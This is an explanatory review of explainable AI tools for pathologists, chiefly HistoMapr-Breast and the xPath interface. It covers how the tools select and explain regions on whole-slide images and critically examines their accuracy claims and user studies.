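# Explainable AI for Pathologists: Tools That Select Regions on Whole-Slide Images, and Whether They Assist or Replace

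## Whole-slide images, regions of interest and what counts as an explanation

Pathologists are doctors who diagnose disease from tissue. Most cancer diagnoses depend on what one of them saw through a microscope, and surgeons and oncologists plan treatment around the diagnosis. Over the past decade, hospitals have begun to scan the glass slides so that pathologists can read them on a screen, and software can analyse the scans. Several companies and university groups now make programs that pick out the areas of a slide most likely to matter, suggest a label such as "cancer" or "benign", and show the pathologist some reason for the suggestion. Software that gives a reason as well as a label is usually called explainable AI.

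### From biopsy to signed report

A biopsy is a small piece of tissue that a doctor takes from a suspicious area, usually to find out what it is. *Decoding (digital) histopathology* (Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes how laboratory staff then fix the sample in formaldehyde to stop it decaying, embed it in paraffin wax and shave off slices 2 to 5 thousandths of a millimetre thick. The slices are almost transparent, so staff stain them, normally with haematoxylin and eosin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink.

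The pathologist begins with the patient's history, because the same slide can support two different diagnoses. For example, Dammak and colleagues note that clinical details may be the only way to tell ulcerative colitis from a form of colitis that accompanies diverticula (small pouches in the bowel wall). The pathologist then views the slide at low magnification (2× or 4×) to see the overall layout, including the edge of a lesion, dead tissue and crowded cells. At 20× or 40×, the pathologist checks the shape of the nuclei and looks for dividing cells. If doubt remains, the next step is often immunohistochemistry, extra staining with antibodies that stick to one particular protein, which takes time and money. The signed report gives the diagnosis and often a degree of certainty, in stock phrases such as "consistent with". *Generating dermatopathology reports from gigapixel whole slide images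 with HistoGPT*, which presents a model that writes reports on skin slides, points out that an expert can recognise some skin cancers in seconds but then needs longer to dictate the findings.

Other slides take a long time to search. A scan of a large piece of tissue at 40× can measure more than 100,000 by 100,000 pixels, or ten billion pixels. Li (2026), in *Digital Pathology and Artificial Intelligence*, recommends a 4K monitor for diagnosis, which shows about 8 million pixels. Viewing the whole slide at full detail would take about 1,200 screenfuls, and a case may include several slides. Pathologists instead use the low-power view to decide where to zoom in, which works well for a tumour that disturbs the layout of the tissue but less well for a few stray cells in a lymph node.

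Pathologists also disagree about the same cells, especially when counting or grading. This affects any claim about accuracy, because studies generally treat other pathologists' opinions as the right answer. Dammak and colleagues list imperfect expert labels among the standard problems of the field. The common remedy is to have a panel of pathologists discuss cases until they agree, which is slow and expensive.

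### How software turns a scan into a result

To make a whole-slide image, a scanner photographs the slide in thousands of small frames, usually through a 20× or 40× lens, and stitches them into one picture (Wang and Odabachian, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*). The file stores the picture at several resolutions, so the pathologist can zoom in and out as on an online map.

An ordinary neural network cannot process ten billion pixels at once, so the software discards the bare glass and cuts the tissue into equal squares, called patches or tiles. A slide of this size yields up to 9,500 patches of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

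Next the software scores the patches, which it can learn to do in two main ways. If pathologists have outlined the tumour on the training slides, every patch has its own label and the network can learn to score patches one by one. But outlining tumours is laborious, and many developers have only the diagnosis from the old report, which applies to the whole slide. They can't label every patch "cancer", since most of a cancer slide may be healthy tissue. Instead they usually use multiple instance learning, in which the model receives all the patches from one slide as a group and learns from the slide's label.

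The model has to combine thousands of patches into one result for the slide. The simplest rule classifies the slide by its most suspicious patch. This makes medical sense, because one patch of cancer makes it a cancer slide, but a single false positive can make a healthy slide positive. If a network wrongly flags one healthy patch in 10,000, and its errors are independent, it will raise a false alarm on about 60% of healthy slides with 9,500 patches.

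A popular alternative is a weighted average, known as attention. One network turns each patch into a list of numbers, *h*. A second, smaller network gives each patch a weight, *a*, and the weights add up to 1. The slide as a whole then becomes

z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

and a final classifier turns *z* into a result. A patch's weight differs from a score for cancer. It measures how much the patch counted in the average, and a patch can count heavily on a slide that the model calls benign.

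The viewer then displays the result for the slide, often with regions of interest marked. A region of interest is any area that a person or a program identifies as relevant to the diagnosis.

A high-magnification patch cut from a whole-slide image lacks the layout of the surrounding tissue, which a pathologist looks at first, and newer ways of combining patches restore only part of it. The software also has to work with the scan it is given, whereas a pathologist who finds a fold or an air bubble can usually ask the laboratory for another slide. It typically has no patient history either. Dammak and colleagues think this matters little for a tool that only points to tumour areas, but a good deal for one meant to deliver the final diagnosis.

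### What a tool can show as its reason

In this field, "explanation" loosely means whatever a tool shows on the screen as the reason for its output. Researchers have to test whether that reason matches what actually drove the output, a property called faithfulness. Four kinds of explanation are common.

- A heatmap is a colour overlay on the slide that shows where the model's patch scores or attention weights are high. The pathologist uses it as a guide to where the model found something.
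- Measured features are numbers that software computes from the tissue, such as the size of the nuclei or the spacing of the glands. The tool shows the measurements behind its prediction, for instance that the nuclei in one area are unusually large.
- Named tissue patterns are terms from the pathologist's own vocabulary, such as "necrosis" (dead tissue), that the tool attaches to an area. The pathologist can go to that area and look for the pattern.
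- Written text is a sentence or a whole report that a language model generates from the image. It may describe the tissue, name a diagnosis or answer a question that the pathologist types in.

### Three jobs called triage, and two ways of reading with AI

Triage originally meant sorting patients by urgency, but people in pathology AI use the word for at least three jobs. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI for cancer pathology, puts both finding small tumour deposits and reordering the queue of cases under one heading, "Detection and Triage".

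In region triage, software ranks the areas within one slide and shows the pathologist the most suspicious ones first. The rest of the slide is still available, so the danger is that a busy pathologist stops after the marked areas.

Case triage sorts whole cases by urgency or difficulty. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* describes a recent example using 848 stomach biopsies from NHS hospitals in Wales. Doctors had sent some of the biopsies as urgent and the rest as routine. Six cancers were among the routine biopsies, for which the median wait for a report reached 26 working days at the slowest site. The software flagged all six, which would have moved them to the front on the first day, but the researchers simulated the new order afterwards, so no patient's report came sooner. If the software ranks a cancer too low, the patient waits longer,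 but a pathologist still reads the slide.

Slide clearing removes that safeguard because the software classifies a slide as negative and takes it out of the queue without anyone reading it. A cancer it misses stays undetected unless something else brings the patient back, which is why slide clearing is central to the argument about replacing pathologists.

When a pathologist does read the slide, the AI output can be used in a second read or a concurrent read. In a second read, the pathologist reaches a diagnosis alone and then sees the output. In *Development of an artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection system*, each pathologist graded a stomach biopsy on a five-step scale without help, then graded it again immediately with the AI output on view. In a concurrent read, the output is available while the pathologist is still deciding. Three English hospitals tried both on prostate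 biopsies in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*.

The choice between a second read and a concurrent read changes what a tool can achieve. A second read can catch the pathologist's errors and shows clearly which diagnoses the AI changed, but it can't save search time because the pathologist has already searched the slide. Region triage saves time only in a concurrent read, but then the pathologist never forms an opinion independently of the software, so it is harder to tell whether they would have been right without it. A claim that "the AI was safe" or "the AI saved time" therefore means little without knowing the tool's job and the reading mode. The review *High Time for Pathology AI* similarly groups tools by intended function, with detection and workflow in separate categories, and calls for evidence for each specific use.

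### Sensitivity, specificity and negative predictive value

Nearly every study of these tools uses the same three measures, defined here with the Welsh stomach biopsies. The software raised a cancer alert on all 40 cancers and on 23 cases without cancer.

| | Cancer alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| No cancer | 23 | 785 | 808 |
| Total | 63 | 785 | 848 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the tool classifies as diseased, which was 40 of 40, or 100%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it classifies as healthy, which was 785 of 808, or 97.2%. "Healthy" here only means free of cancer. Negative predictive value is the share of the tool's negative results that are correct, which was 785 of 785, or 100%.

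Those results are very good, but 40 cancers is a small sample. A tool that misses 7% of cancers would still have about a one in twenty chance of catching all 40. More than a third of the alerts were also false, which is tolerable when an alert only moves a case up the queue.

Negative predictive value needs careful interpretation because it depends on how common the disease is. In the Welsh sample, a program that never raised an alert would have a negative predictive value of 95.3% and a sensitivity of zero. A tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a negative predictive value of 99.4% if 5% of the slides contain cancer, but 90% if half of them do. Negative predictive value is the most important figure for slide clearing, because nobody reads the slides that the tool marks as negative.

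### Too few pathologists, and not many scanners

Much of the case for these tools starts from a shortage of pathologists. *Duodenal Biopsy Audit* quotes an average of 14 pathologists per million people across 162 countries. Shu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in the China pathologist workforce From 2010 to 2022*, estimate about 17,700 in China, or roughly 13 per million, and quote 64 per million for the United States in 2022. The number of pathologists in China grew by 84% in twelve years, while visits to cancer clinics more than quadrupled. But clinic visits are only a rough proxy for biopsies, and new cancer cases per pathologist fell between 2010 and 2018, so the Chinese evidence is mixed.

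Lord Carter of Coles chaired a review of UK pathology for the Institute of Biomedical Science, a professional body for laboratory scientists. *Review 2026* (2026) found that 84% of NHS trusts with pathology services have at least one vacant consultant post, and that 12% of consultant posts in histopathology, the tissue branch of the field, are empty. The share of trusts meeting the 10-day target for histopathology reports fell from 14% in 2020 to 2% in 2025, though many more trusts were submitting figures by 2025. As much as 30% of the work may now go to outside providers. The Royal College of Pathologists (RCPath) surveyed its members in early 2025, and its *Workforce census* found that 47% of pathologists are 50 or older and 54% lack the time to complete their daily workload. England's cancer plan nevertheless aims for 98% of histopathology reports within 10 days by March 2029, which the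 RCPath calls "ambitious" given the vacancies.

Lord Carter's team advise against treating AI as a near-term fix for staff shortages or slow reports, because it depends on digital infrastructure that many services haven't built.

The most basic of those foundations is a scanner, and most laboratories in the United States don't use one. The Food and Drug Administration approved the first whole-slide system for primary diagnosis, meaning diagnosis from the scan instead of the glass slide, in 2017. In 2025 the College of American Pathologists surveyed 378 practice leaders, and its *How Many Practices are Using Digital Pathology?* (2026) reports that 26% of practices digitise slides and only 15% use the scans for primary diagnosis. A different survey by the college found 28% digitising in 2024, up from 20% in 2022, so growth may have stalled, or the two surveys may have reached different people.

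Adoption is further along in Europe, where France, Sweden, the Netherlands, the UK and Spain all report rates above 50%, according to *Who's Topping the Digital Charts?* (Bristow, 2026), an interview with the market research firm KLAS. These percentages can overstate use, because a laboratory may count as digital while scanning only a small part of its work. In *Digital Pathology in South Africa*, nearly all of the 71 histopathologists who answered had some experience of digital slides, but only 22% used them for routine diagnosis and 3% did so daily. KLAS has also found organisations that installed a digital workflow, only for their pathologists to refuse to use it because it was slower than the microscope.

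## HistoMapr-Breast: ranked regions with a "Why?" button

HistoMapr-Breast is software for reading breast core biopsies, thin cylinders of tissue taken from a suspicious area with a hollow needle. It picks out regions of the scan, labels and ranks them, and gives a reason for a label when the pathologist clicks a button marked "Why?". SpIntellx, a spin-off from the University of Pittsburgh, makes the software. *Explainable AI (xAI) for Anatomic Pathology* (Tosun, Pullara and colleagues, 2020) presents it as a transparent alternative to "black-box" AI. Four of the paper's six authors worked for the company. The most detailed description is in SpIntellx's patent *Explainable AI (xAI) platform for computational pathology*, which goes back to a March 2019 filing.

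The software sorts tissue into four categories: invasive carcinoma, which is cancer that has spread into the surrounding tissue; ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), which is cancer still confined to the milk ducts; benign tissue with a high risk of later cancer; and benign tissue with a low risk. The high-risk benign group includes atypical ductal hyperplasia (ADH), a build-up of abnormal cells inside a duct. A diagnosis of ADH can lead to surgery and years of extra screening, and pathologists often disagree about whether a patient has it. SpIntellx based much of its case for the tool on this diagnosis.

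### How the software finds and labels a region

The software first evens out the stain colours. It then breaks the tissue into small circular blobs of similar colour, called superpixels, and sorts them into purple (mostly nuclei), pink (mostly connective tissue, or stroma) and white (empty space, including the hollow centre of a duct). Four steps turn the blobs into regions:

1. Connect the centres of neighbouring superpixels in a mesh of triangles.
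2. Within each colour, keep a link only if the two neighbours are closer than a threshold, which is at least the median distance between neighbours.
3. Treat each set of linked superpixels as one segment.
4. Combine the purple and white segments. Where they overlap, the purple segment takes the shared area.

A duct is roughly a ring of nuclei around a space, so the result often outlines a duct. Training this stage requires no hand-drawn outlines.

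Next the software takes 196 measurements of every nucleus in each region, such as size, shape and texture, and uses them to group the nuclei into three types, roughly normal, atypical and very irregular. Adding stroma and empty space gives five kinds of object. For each object, the software then records which kinds of object lie next to each other, up to five steps away. Five kinds of object can form 15 kinds of pair, so five steps give 75 numbers per object. A clustering program groups similar sets of numbers into recurring patterns. In a pilot with 46 cases it found 18 patterns, and the software described each region by a list of 18 proportions, *p*, one for each pattern.

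A classifier turns those proportions into a label. In the pilot this was logistic regression, which adds up weighted evidence:

score = b₀ + b₁p₁ + b₂p₂ + … + b₁₈p₁₈

The weights, *b*, come from training, and a standard formula converts the score into a probability. For example, if pattern 5 has a weight of +4 for ADH and makes up 20% of a region, it adds 0.8 to the score. If pattern 15 has a weight of −3 and makes up 10%, it subtracts 0.3. The score for a different diagnosis uses the same proportions with different weights.

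This is the best argument for explaining a result with measured features. If the panel lists the terms of this sum, it shows exactly what produced the label. But the patent also covers decision trees and neural networks, and decision trees did best in SpIntellx's larger test. A decision tree follows a series of yes/no questions rather than adding up terms, so the developers would need another way to calculate each feature's contribution. How accurately the panel explains a label therefore depends on which version is running, and the patent reports no test of that accuracy.

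The words in the panel also describe the numbers only indirectly, because pathologists named each pattern after looking at regions rich in it. *Explainable AI (xAI) Platform for Computational Pathology* (2023), a later application in the same patent family, uses tentative wording for these names. For example, pattern 5 "appeared to correlate" with a rigid structure and cobblestoned cells. A name may describe only part of what was measured, even when the measurement is right.

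### What the pathologist sees first

The software can process a slide in under two minutes, so it can prepare cases overnight. When the pathologist opens a case, the slide is in the centre of the screen with one region outlined in green. Patient details and a provisional diagnosis are on the left, and the other slides are on the right. The bottom of the screen has the region's label, the "Why?" button, buttons to agree, disagree or mark the label as uncertain, and a row of thumbnails with the most worrying region first. When the pathologist clicks "Finalize", the software uses the responses to draft a report in standard terminology. The pathologist can see the suggested diagnosis before forming an opinion, so this is a concurrent read.

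HistoMapr orders the thumbnails by a risk metric that combines the severity of the label with a confidence score. SpIntellx says the most severe regions usually come first, and regions of equal severity are sorted from most to least confident. For example, five regions would appear in this order: invasive carcinoma at 0.60, ADH at 0.85, ADH at 0.55, benign at 0.95 and benign at 0.50.

The last thumbnail then shows the region labeled benign with the lowest confidence, which is a likely place for a missed lesion. The company also expects the pathologist to go through the later regions quickly, and the software may merge several benign regions into one. The patent allows uncertainty to raise a region's rank, which would solve the problem, but does not require this.

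### The "Why?" panel

The company's public example comes from *Spatial Analytics with Explainable AI for Anatomic Pathology*, a talk by its co-founder, Chennubhotla. The software labels a duct "Atypical Ductal Hyperplasia (ADH)" with a confidence score of 0.85. Clicking "Why?" brings up five key findings, most of which can be matched to patterns in the patent documents.

| Finding in the panel | Pattern it seems to come from |
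|---|---|
| Strong rigid architecture | Pilot pattern 5, rigid structure and cobblestoned cells |
| Very high stromal density | Pilot pattern 9, dense connective tissue right around the duct |
| Uniform nuclear spacing | A pattern from the larger study, more common in high-risk lesions |
| Apocrine & atypical nuclei | A pattern from the larger study (apocrine cells resemble those of sweat glands) |
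| Non-hyperplastic tissue | Pilot pattern 15, which "seemed to correlate with hyperplasticity" |

A pathologist can check most of this by looking at the duct, which is an advantage over a bare label. Some findings are less helpful. "Atypical nuclei" nearly restates the diagnosis, and "non-hyperplastic tissue" is a strange reason for diagnosing a hyperplasia. It presumably means that the duct lacks the pattern of ordinary, harmless hyperplasia, but the pathologist has to guess that.

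The meaning of a 0.85 score is also unclear. SpIntellx describes several ways to calculate the score, including counts of the feature types that support the label and statistical *t*-values, but reports no check that labels scored 0.85 are right 85% of the time.

The patent sets a more ambitious standard than this panel. It lists six things that a user should learn:

1. **Why.** The measured features, each with a plus or minus score for the label.
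2. **Why not.** A ranked list of alternative diagnoses, each with its own pluses and minuses.
3. **When the software succeeds.** The listed features match what the pathologist sees in the region.
4. **When it fails.** The listed features clash with what the pathologist sees.
5. **When to trust it.** The pathologist judges this from the first four points across all the regions.
6. **When not to trust it.** The pathologist can set the software aside and read the whole slide by hand.

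The published example covers only the first item, and only partly, because it has no plus or minus scores. It shows no alternative diagnosis and no evidence against ADH. For a borderline lesion, the pathologist probably needs the evidence against the label most. SpIntellx describes other versions that list the pros and cons of several diagnoses. Another version shows similar regions from earlier cases, but the illustrated regions are also labeled ADH, so they can only reinforce that label. A similar-looking duct with a different diagnosis would test the label better.

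The last four items describe the pathologist's judgment, which the software can only support. They work well when the software has misread the tissue, for instance when it lists "strong rigid architecture" for a duct full of loose, crowded cells, but less well when it describes every feature correctly and still gives the wrong label. They also depend on the user's skill, so trainees, who have the most to gain from the advice, are the least able to spot a mismatch between the description and the tissue.

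In its patent, SpIntellx proposes asking users whether the explanations are clear, satisfying and sufficiently detailed, and predicts that its tool would do well. Satisfaction is a poor measure, since a fluent but wrong explanation may also satisfy people. The patent also suggests a better test, whether users can predict the software's output, including in unusual cases, but gives no results.

### Which pathologist gets the case

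The same labels and scores can drive case triage. The patent claims this rule:

1. Compute a severity score for the slide from its labels, and a confidence level from the scores of its regions.
2. If severity is at or above a threshold, send the slide to a "rush" pathologist for quick review.
3. Otherwise, if confidence is at or below a threshold, send it to a subspecialist.
4. Otherwise, send it to a generalist, sharing the work evenly.

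The three cases below are invented. Each case's severity is that of its most severe label, from 1 (low-risk benign) to 4 (invasive), with a threshold of 3. Its confidence is the average over all its regions, with a threshold of 0.75.

| Case | Regions | Severity | Confidence | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One invasive at 0.55, one benign at 0.65 | 4 | 0.60 | Rush pathologist |
| B | One ADH at 0.60, three benign at 0.70 | 2 | 0.68 | Subspecialist |
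| C | Forty benign at 0.95, one benign at 0.45 | 1 | 0.94 | Generalist |

In case B, the rule works as the designers intended and sends a doubtful atypical lesion to an expert. Case A gets fast attention, but the rule doesn't account for its low confidence, and SpIntellx says the rush pathologist is typically a non-specialist. In case C, forty easy regions hide the doubtful one. That number is realistic, since slides in the company's larger study had about 41 regions each. The patent also includes a variant that sends a case to a subspecialist if any region falls below the threshold. This would catch case C but would probably send experts many more cases.

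The claimed rule would send the ADH example at 0.85 to a generalist, even though SpIntellx uses that diagnosis to show why pathologists need help. This conflicts with another passage in the patent, which sends confident atypical findings to a subspecialist. The safety of the system depends on which passage the programmers follow.

How much routing helps also depends on the laboratory's backlog. *Computational pathology*, a survey of the field, notes that some regulators already expect reports on 90% of biopsies within 48 hours. It concludes that case triage has no clinical benefit in laboratories that meet such targets, but could save lives in those that are falling behind. That conclusion is about urgency, and sending hard cases to experts could still improve accuracy even in laboratories that meet the targets.

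### Safety, bias and accountability

SpIntellx argues that pathologists can use the software safely because they can monitor it in real time for each patient, instead of relying on its average accuracy. This is reasonable for regions whose explanation panel the pathologist opens. But the panel appears only on request, and a busy pathologist has little reason to click "Why?" on the thirtieth thumbnail labeled benign, so the check is weakest for false negatives.

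The company also makes a much bolder claim, that a user can tell from the feedback whether the software learned from a biased dataset. I don't think a feature list can support that.

Suppose the training slides included few patients under 40, and as a result the software misses half of the atypia in younger women. For each missed region, the panel would list sensible reasons for a benign label, such as "benign stroma". The fault would show up only when someone compared error rates between younger and older patients, which a panel about one region doesn't include.

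Explanations can expose some kinds of bias. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* describes heatmaps that helped researchers find hidden biases, sometimes from a single image. These heatmaps work at the level of pixels, so they can highlight something irrelevant that nobody thought to look for, whereas HistoMapr's panel can only report patterns from a fixed list. The researchers were also running planned experiments, while a pathologist has a case to finish.

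The design could add bias. SpIntellx suggests feeding pathologists' responses from routine work back into the training data. If pathologists accept wrong labels, the next version would be trained on those labels as if they were correct.

The claim about accountability is easier to support. The software stores the evidence behind each label and tracks whether the pathologist agreed, so a hospital could later reconstruct what was on the screen. The record doesn't show how carefully the pathologist looked before clicking "agree", and it doesn't settle who is legally responsible for a mistake.

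### Tissue outside the marked regions

SpIntellx says that the software scans the whole image and so minimises the chance of missing disease. But abnormal cells that are too scattered for the grouping steps to link may never become a region, and would then get no label, score, thumbnail or "Why?" button.

This is a plausible weakness for a tool that looks for ducts, because some invasive cancers grow as scattered cells or thin strands. The company expects measurements of the nuclei to be enough to recognise invasive cancer where there are no ducts, but the software takes those measurements only after it has marked a region. Prostate software has had a related problem. *Histopathology*, a review of digital methods, suggests that programs graded prostate cancer less accurately because they relied on glands, which are absent from high-grade tumours. That explanation is tentative and concerns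 grading, so it is only a parallel.

As SpIntellx says, the pathologist can still open the full slide and look at the unmarked tissue. But the time savings come mostly from not searching the whole slide, so a pathologist who does the full search loses much of the benefit.

The company's accuracy figures can't show how often this happens, because the experts labelled only regions that the software had found. The chance of detecting a lesion is the share of lesions the software marks multiplied by the share of those it labels correctly. If the software marked 90% of ADH lesions and labelled 88% of those correctly, it would detect about 79%.

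### Where the 56% and the 88% come from

Chennubhotla's slides claim "56% less time" and a sensitivity of 88% for ADH, against 48% for pathologists without the guide.

The time figure comes from a simulation of computer-assisted diagnosis. *Explainable AI (xAI) Platform for Computational Pathology* reports that the simulation suggested the tool could be 56% more efficient than a microscope for breast core biopsies. The paper doesn't report timing pathologists as they used the tool on real cases. "56% more efficient" also may not mean "56% less time". If efficiency means cases per hour, a 56% gain cuts the time per case by 36%. Cutting the time by 56% would mean reading 2.3 times as many cases in the same time.

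The comparison of 88% with 48% isn't controlled. The 88% is a sensitivity from SpIntellx's own study of 46 cases with ADH, while the 48% is a rate of agreement among pathologists from a study that Joann Elmore and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2015. Different people read different slides in the two studies. The slides may have differed in difficulty, and the comparison can't separate that from the effect of the software.

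The 88% sensitivity is also reported without a specificity, so readers can't tell how many harmless ducts the software called ADH. The patent reports an F-score of 83% on what seems to be the same data. An F-score combines sensitivity with precision, the share of positive labels that are correct. If both figures describe the same test, precision was about 79%, so about one in five ADH labels was wrong.

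SpIntellx's larger study, which used 4,865 slides and 1,077 test regions, had less favorable results. The software's sensitivity was 66% when separating high-risk from low-risk benign tissue. This figure isn't strictly comparable to the earlier one because the high-risk group includes other lesions besides ADH, but it is probably a better guide to how the software performs on difficult benign tissue.

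### Pathologists with and without the tool

The larger study directly compared labelling with and without the software's advice. Three expert pathologists labelled 4,462 regions without advice, and their majority label counted as the correct answer. The company dropped the 181 regions with no majority and chose 1,077 of the rest, balanced across the four categories. Two fellows (doctors in specialist training) labelled these regions first without advice, then with the software's suggestion and key findings on the screen.

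| Average of two fellows | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 66.6% | 91.1% |
| Sensitivity, invasive carcinoma | 83.6% | 96.7% |
| Sensitivity, DCIS | 76.3% | 91.4% |
| Sensitivity, high-risk benign | 26.7% | 78.5% |
| Sensitivity, low-risk benign | 72.0% | 95.7% |

These are large gains, and the suggestions probably caused much of them, since random changes of mind wouldn't push both fellows so far towards the experts' answers. But *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites an earlier finding that pathologists who reread the same breast biopsies after six months agreed with their own diagnosis of atypia only 53% of the time. Because diagnoses can vary this much, the study needed a control group to reread the regions without advice, and SpIntellx reports none. It also doesn't give the interval between the two rounds,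 so the fellows may have remembered some regions.

The study has other limitations. It had only two readers, and judging by the reported spread, their unaided sensitivities for high-risk lesions differed by at least 30 points. The software also learned from the same three experts whose majority vote defined the right answer, so a fellow who followed its suggestions would move towards those experts' habits, whether or not the habits were correct. The experts worked quickly, at about 700 regions an hour, or five seconds each.

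When the three experts relabelled the 1,077 regions with the software's advice, SpIntellx found that their agreement rose from 0.66 to 0.75 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. SpIntellx's white paper, *HistoMapr™ Computational Pathology Platform*, gives the starting figure as 0.63. With four equally common categories, a rise from 0.66 to 0.75 means two experts went from agreeing on about 75% of regions to about 81%. People who see the same suggestion tend to agree more even if it is wrong, so the rise is weak evidence that their labels became more accurate.

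The study also doesn't show that the explanations helped. The label and the key findings appeared together, so the whole gain could have come from the label. Comparing the label alone with the label plus findings would have shown whether the findings helped, which is the most important question for an explainable tool. Readers also saw one pre-cropped region at a time, so the study didn't test the ranked thumbnails or the risk that readers would miss tissue the tool hadn't marked.

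### "Augment and not replace"

Chennubhotla's slides say that explainable AI "will augment and not replace pathologists", who stay in control of the final decision. The patent also calls HistoMapr an assistive system, and it is not designed to issue a diagnosis without a pathologist.

The white paper does describe software that could take over other parts of the job. A supervising pathologist would at first use the triage software to assign cases, and SpIntellx expects the software to take over that role once it has proved accurate. The company also predicts that its quality-control software will "augment/replace" the existing manual checks, in which pathologists review a random 5 to 15% of cases. So the promise covers signing the report, but the company planned to automate some of the supervision around it. Using software to choose cases for a second look may be an improvement, since random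 selection misses most errors, but the same company's software could then be suggesting diagnoses and choosing which ones to check.

### What happened next

In July 2020, CellNetix (2020), a pathology laboratory company in the Pacific Northwest, announced that it would help validate HistoMapr-Breast. Chennubhotla called this "the final step in our commercialization process" in the clinical laboratory trade magazine CLP. In its June 2021 white paper (*HistoMapr™ Whitepaper v1.0 Released*, 2021), SpIntellx described the validation as still under way and offered the platform as an online service. SpIntellx also agreed to connect the tool to Dynamyx, Inspirata's digital pathology platform, according to a press release carried by Content Engine.

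CellNetix and SpIntellx don't appear to have published results from the validation. The white paper and the patent documents mention no FDA clearance for HistoMapr-Breast and no hospital that uses it for routine diagnosis. Clearance doesn't require a published paper, so only the FDA's own lists could rule it out.

Meanwhile, the company seems to have turned towards drug research. By 2022 SpIntellx was using the name PredxBio and promoting its tissue analysis at a large cancer research conference. That September, DeciBio's *Explainable, Unbiased AI and Computational Systems Pathology* (2022), an interview with two PredxBio executives, focused on linking tissue features to cancer biology and on tests that match patients to drugs.

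## xPath and NaviPath: two interfaces designed with pathologists

Researchers based mainly at the University of California, Los Angeles designed the xPath and NaviPath prototypes after watching pathologists read slides and asking what slowed them down. HistoMapr-Breast, by contrast, began as a way of measuring tissue, and pathologists named the measurements afterwards. xPath suggests a grade for a brain tumour and lets the pathologist trace the grade back to single cells. NaviPath suggests where to look for dividing cells. Both date from between 2020 and 2023, so newer image models would probably make fewer mistakes, but the test sessions still give detailed evidence of how pathologists use such interfaces.

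### How pathologists search a slide

A pathologist who misses a tumour may have looked at it and misjudged it, or the tumour may never have appeared on the screen at a magnification high enough to recognise it. Thai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PathoGaze1.0*, call the second case a navigation error. They tracked the eyes, mouse and viewport (the part of the slide visible on the screen) of 11 pathologists searching 397 lymph node slides for breast cancer that had spread.

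In one example, a pathologist never looked directly at a tumour deposit 0.27 mm wide and made the wrong diagnosis. Another pathologist went through 135 views of a slide with a 0.28 mm deposit, mostly at high zoom, and still got the diagnosis wrong. A tool that points to small deposits could help in both situations.

A slide viewer can also log the viewport without an eye tracker. Ghezloo, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust ROI Detection in Whole Slide Images Guided by Pathologists' Viewing Patterns*, used such logs from 856 readings of 172 skin biopsies. They treated three behaviours as signs of interest:

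- zooming in on an area and then out again
- moving less than 100 pixels without changing the zoom
- staying on one view for more than two seconds (they ignored anything over a minute, since the pathologist had probably stopped reading)

They added up the viewing time for every pixel and trained a network to predict the resulting heatmap. The network did this better than older methods based on colour and texture. *PathStream* (2026) extends the idea by training a diagnostic assistant on recordings of five pathologists panning and zooming through 1,791 slides.

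Viewing time is an imperfect guide to importance. A pathologist may linger on an area because it is confusing, and Ghezloo and colleagues warn that their regions include distractions. They reduced this problem by dropping readings whose diagnosis was far from the experts'. But a model trained on viewing behavior also learns to ignore whatever most pathologists skip. Viewing logs also don't record why someone looked at an area, which is easier to learn by asking.

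### xPath: a grade with its evidence underneath

xPath grades meningiomas, the most common tumours that start in the adult brain. Grade 1 tumours need surgery or radiotherapy, while grades 2 and 3 often need both. World Health Organization guidelines set the grade from several criteria. A tumour is grade 2 if it has 4 to 19 mitoses (dividing cells) in ten adjacent high-power fields, each field being the area visible through a microscope at 400×. It is also grade 2 if it has invaded the brain or shows at least three of five other features, such as necrosis. Twenty or more mitoses make it grade 3.

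Gu, Liang and colleagues, in *Improving Workflow Integration with xPath*, the journal version published in December 2022, describe how they began. Four neuropathologists with 9 to 44 years of experience thought aloud while examining a meningioma slide, and then answered questions about their work. They described three problems:

- **Time.** A case usually has 8 to 12 routine slides. If nothing obviously malignant turns up, the pathologist has to search all of them at high power, which can take hours.
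- **Vague rules.** The guidelines ask for a count in ten adjacent fields but don't say which ten, so two pathologists can count in different places and reach different grades.
- **Memory.** Less experienced pathologists struggle to keep track of several criteria at once, including where on the slides they saw each one.

Most earlier software didn't fit this work because it assessed one criterion on one kind of stain, while a pathologist combines many criteria and often consults Ki-67, an antibody stain that marks dividing cells. Its results also came with little explanation. The interviews suggested that the way senior pathologists work with trainees would be a better model. In xPath, the software takes the trainee's role of marking areas and looking for particular features, and the pathologist checks the findings and builds on them.

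The screen opens with a suggested grade above a list of eight criteria, and an arrow marks the criterion that decided the grade. For example, if the software counts 12 mitoses in the busiest block of ten fields, the arrow points to that count, which alone makes the tumour grade 2. Clicking the count lists the cells included in it, each with a probability, a confidence level and a saliency map, a small heatmap of the pixels that support the label. Clicking a cell moves the main viewer to its location on the slide and shows it inside a box the size of a high-power field.

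The pathologist can approve a cell, decline it or mark it as uncertain, and can also override a whole criterion. xPath then updates the grade. In the example, declining nine of the 12 cells would leave three mitoses, and the grade would drop to 1 unless another criterion supported grade 2.

The software derives the grade from the listed findings using a published rule, so that part of the explanation is exact. The explanation is weaker for individual cells, because a neural network classifies them as mitoses or not, and the saliency map only approximates how it does so. Some maps highlighted the wrong spot or scattered colour across the image, and two participants found them hard to interpret. Another participant used the maps to infer that the software was probably misclassifying neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, as mitoses.

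### Testing xPath

Gu, Liang and colleagues (2020) tested xPath with 12 pathologists, eight of them residents (doctors still training in pathology). Each graded one case in an ordinary slide viewer and one to four other cases with xPath.

| | Ordinary viewer | xPath |
|---|---|---|
| Correct grades | 7 of 12 | 17 of 20 |
| Grade too low | 4 | 3 |
| Grade too high | 1 | 0 |
| Average time per case | 5 min 56 s | 7 min 13 s |

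The gain in accuracy is encouraging but could be due to chance. If xPath made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 12% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Participants who learned and worked faster contributed more xPath cases, and one participant had helped shape the tool in the earlier interviews.

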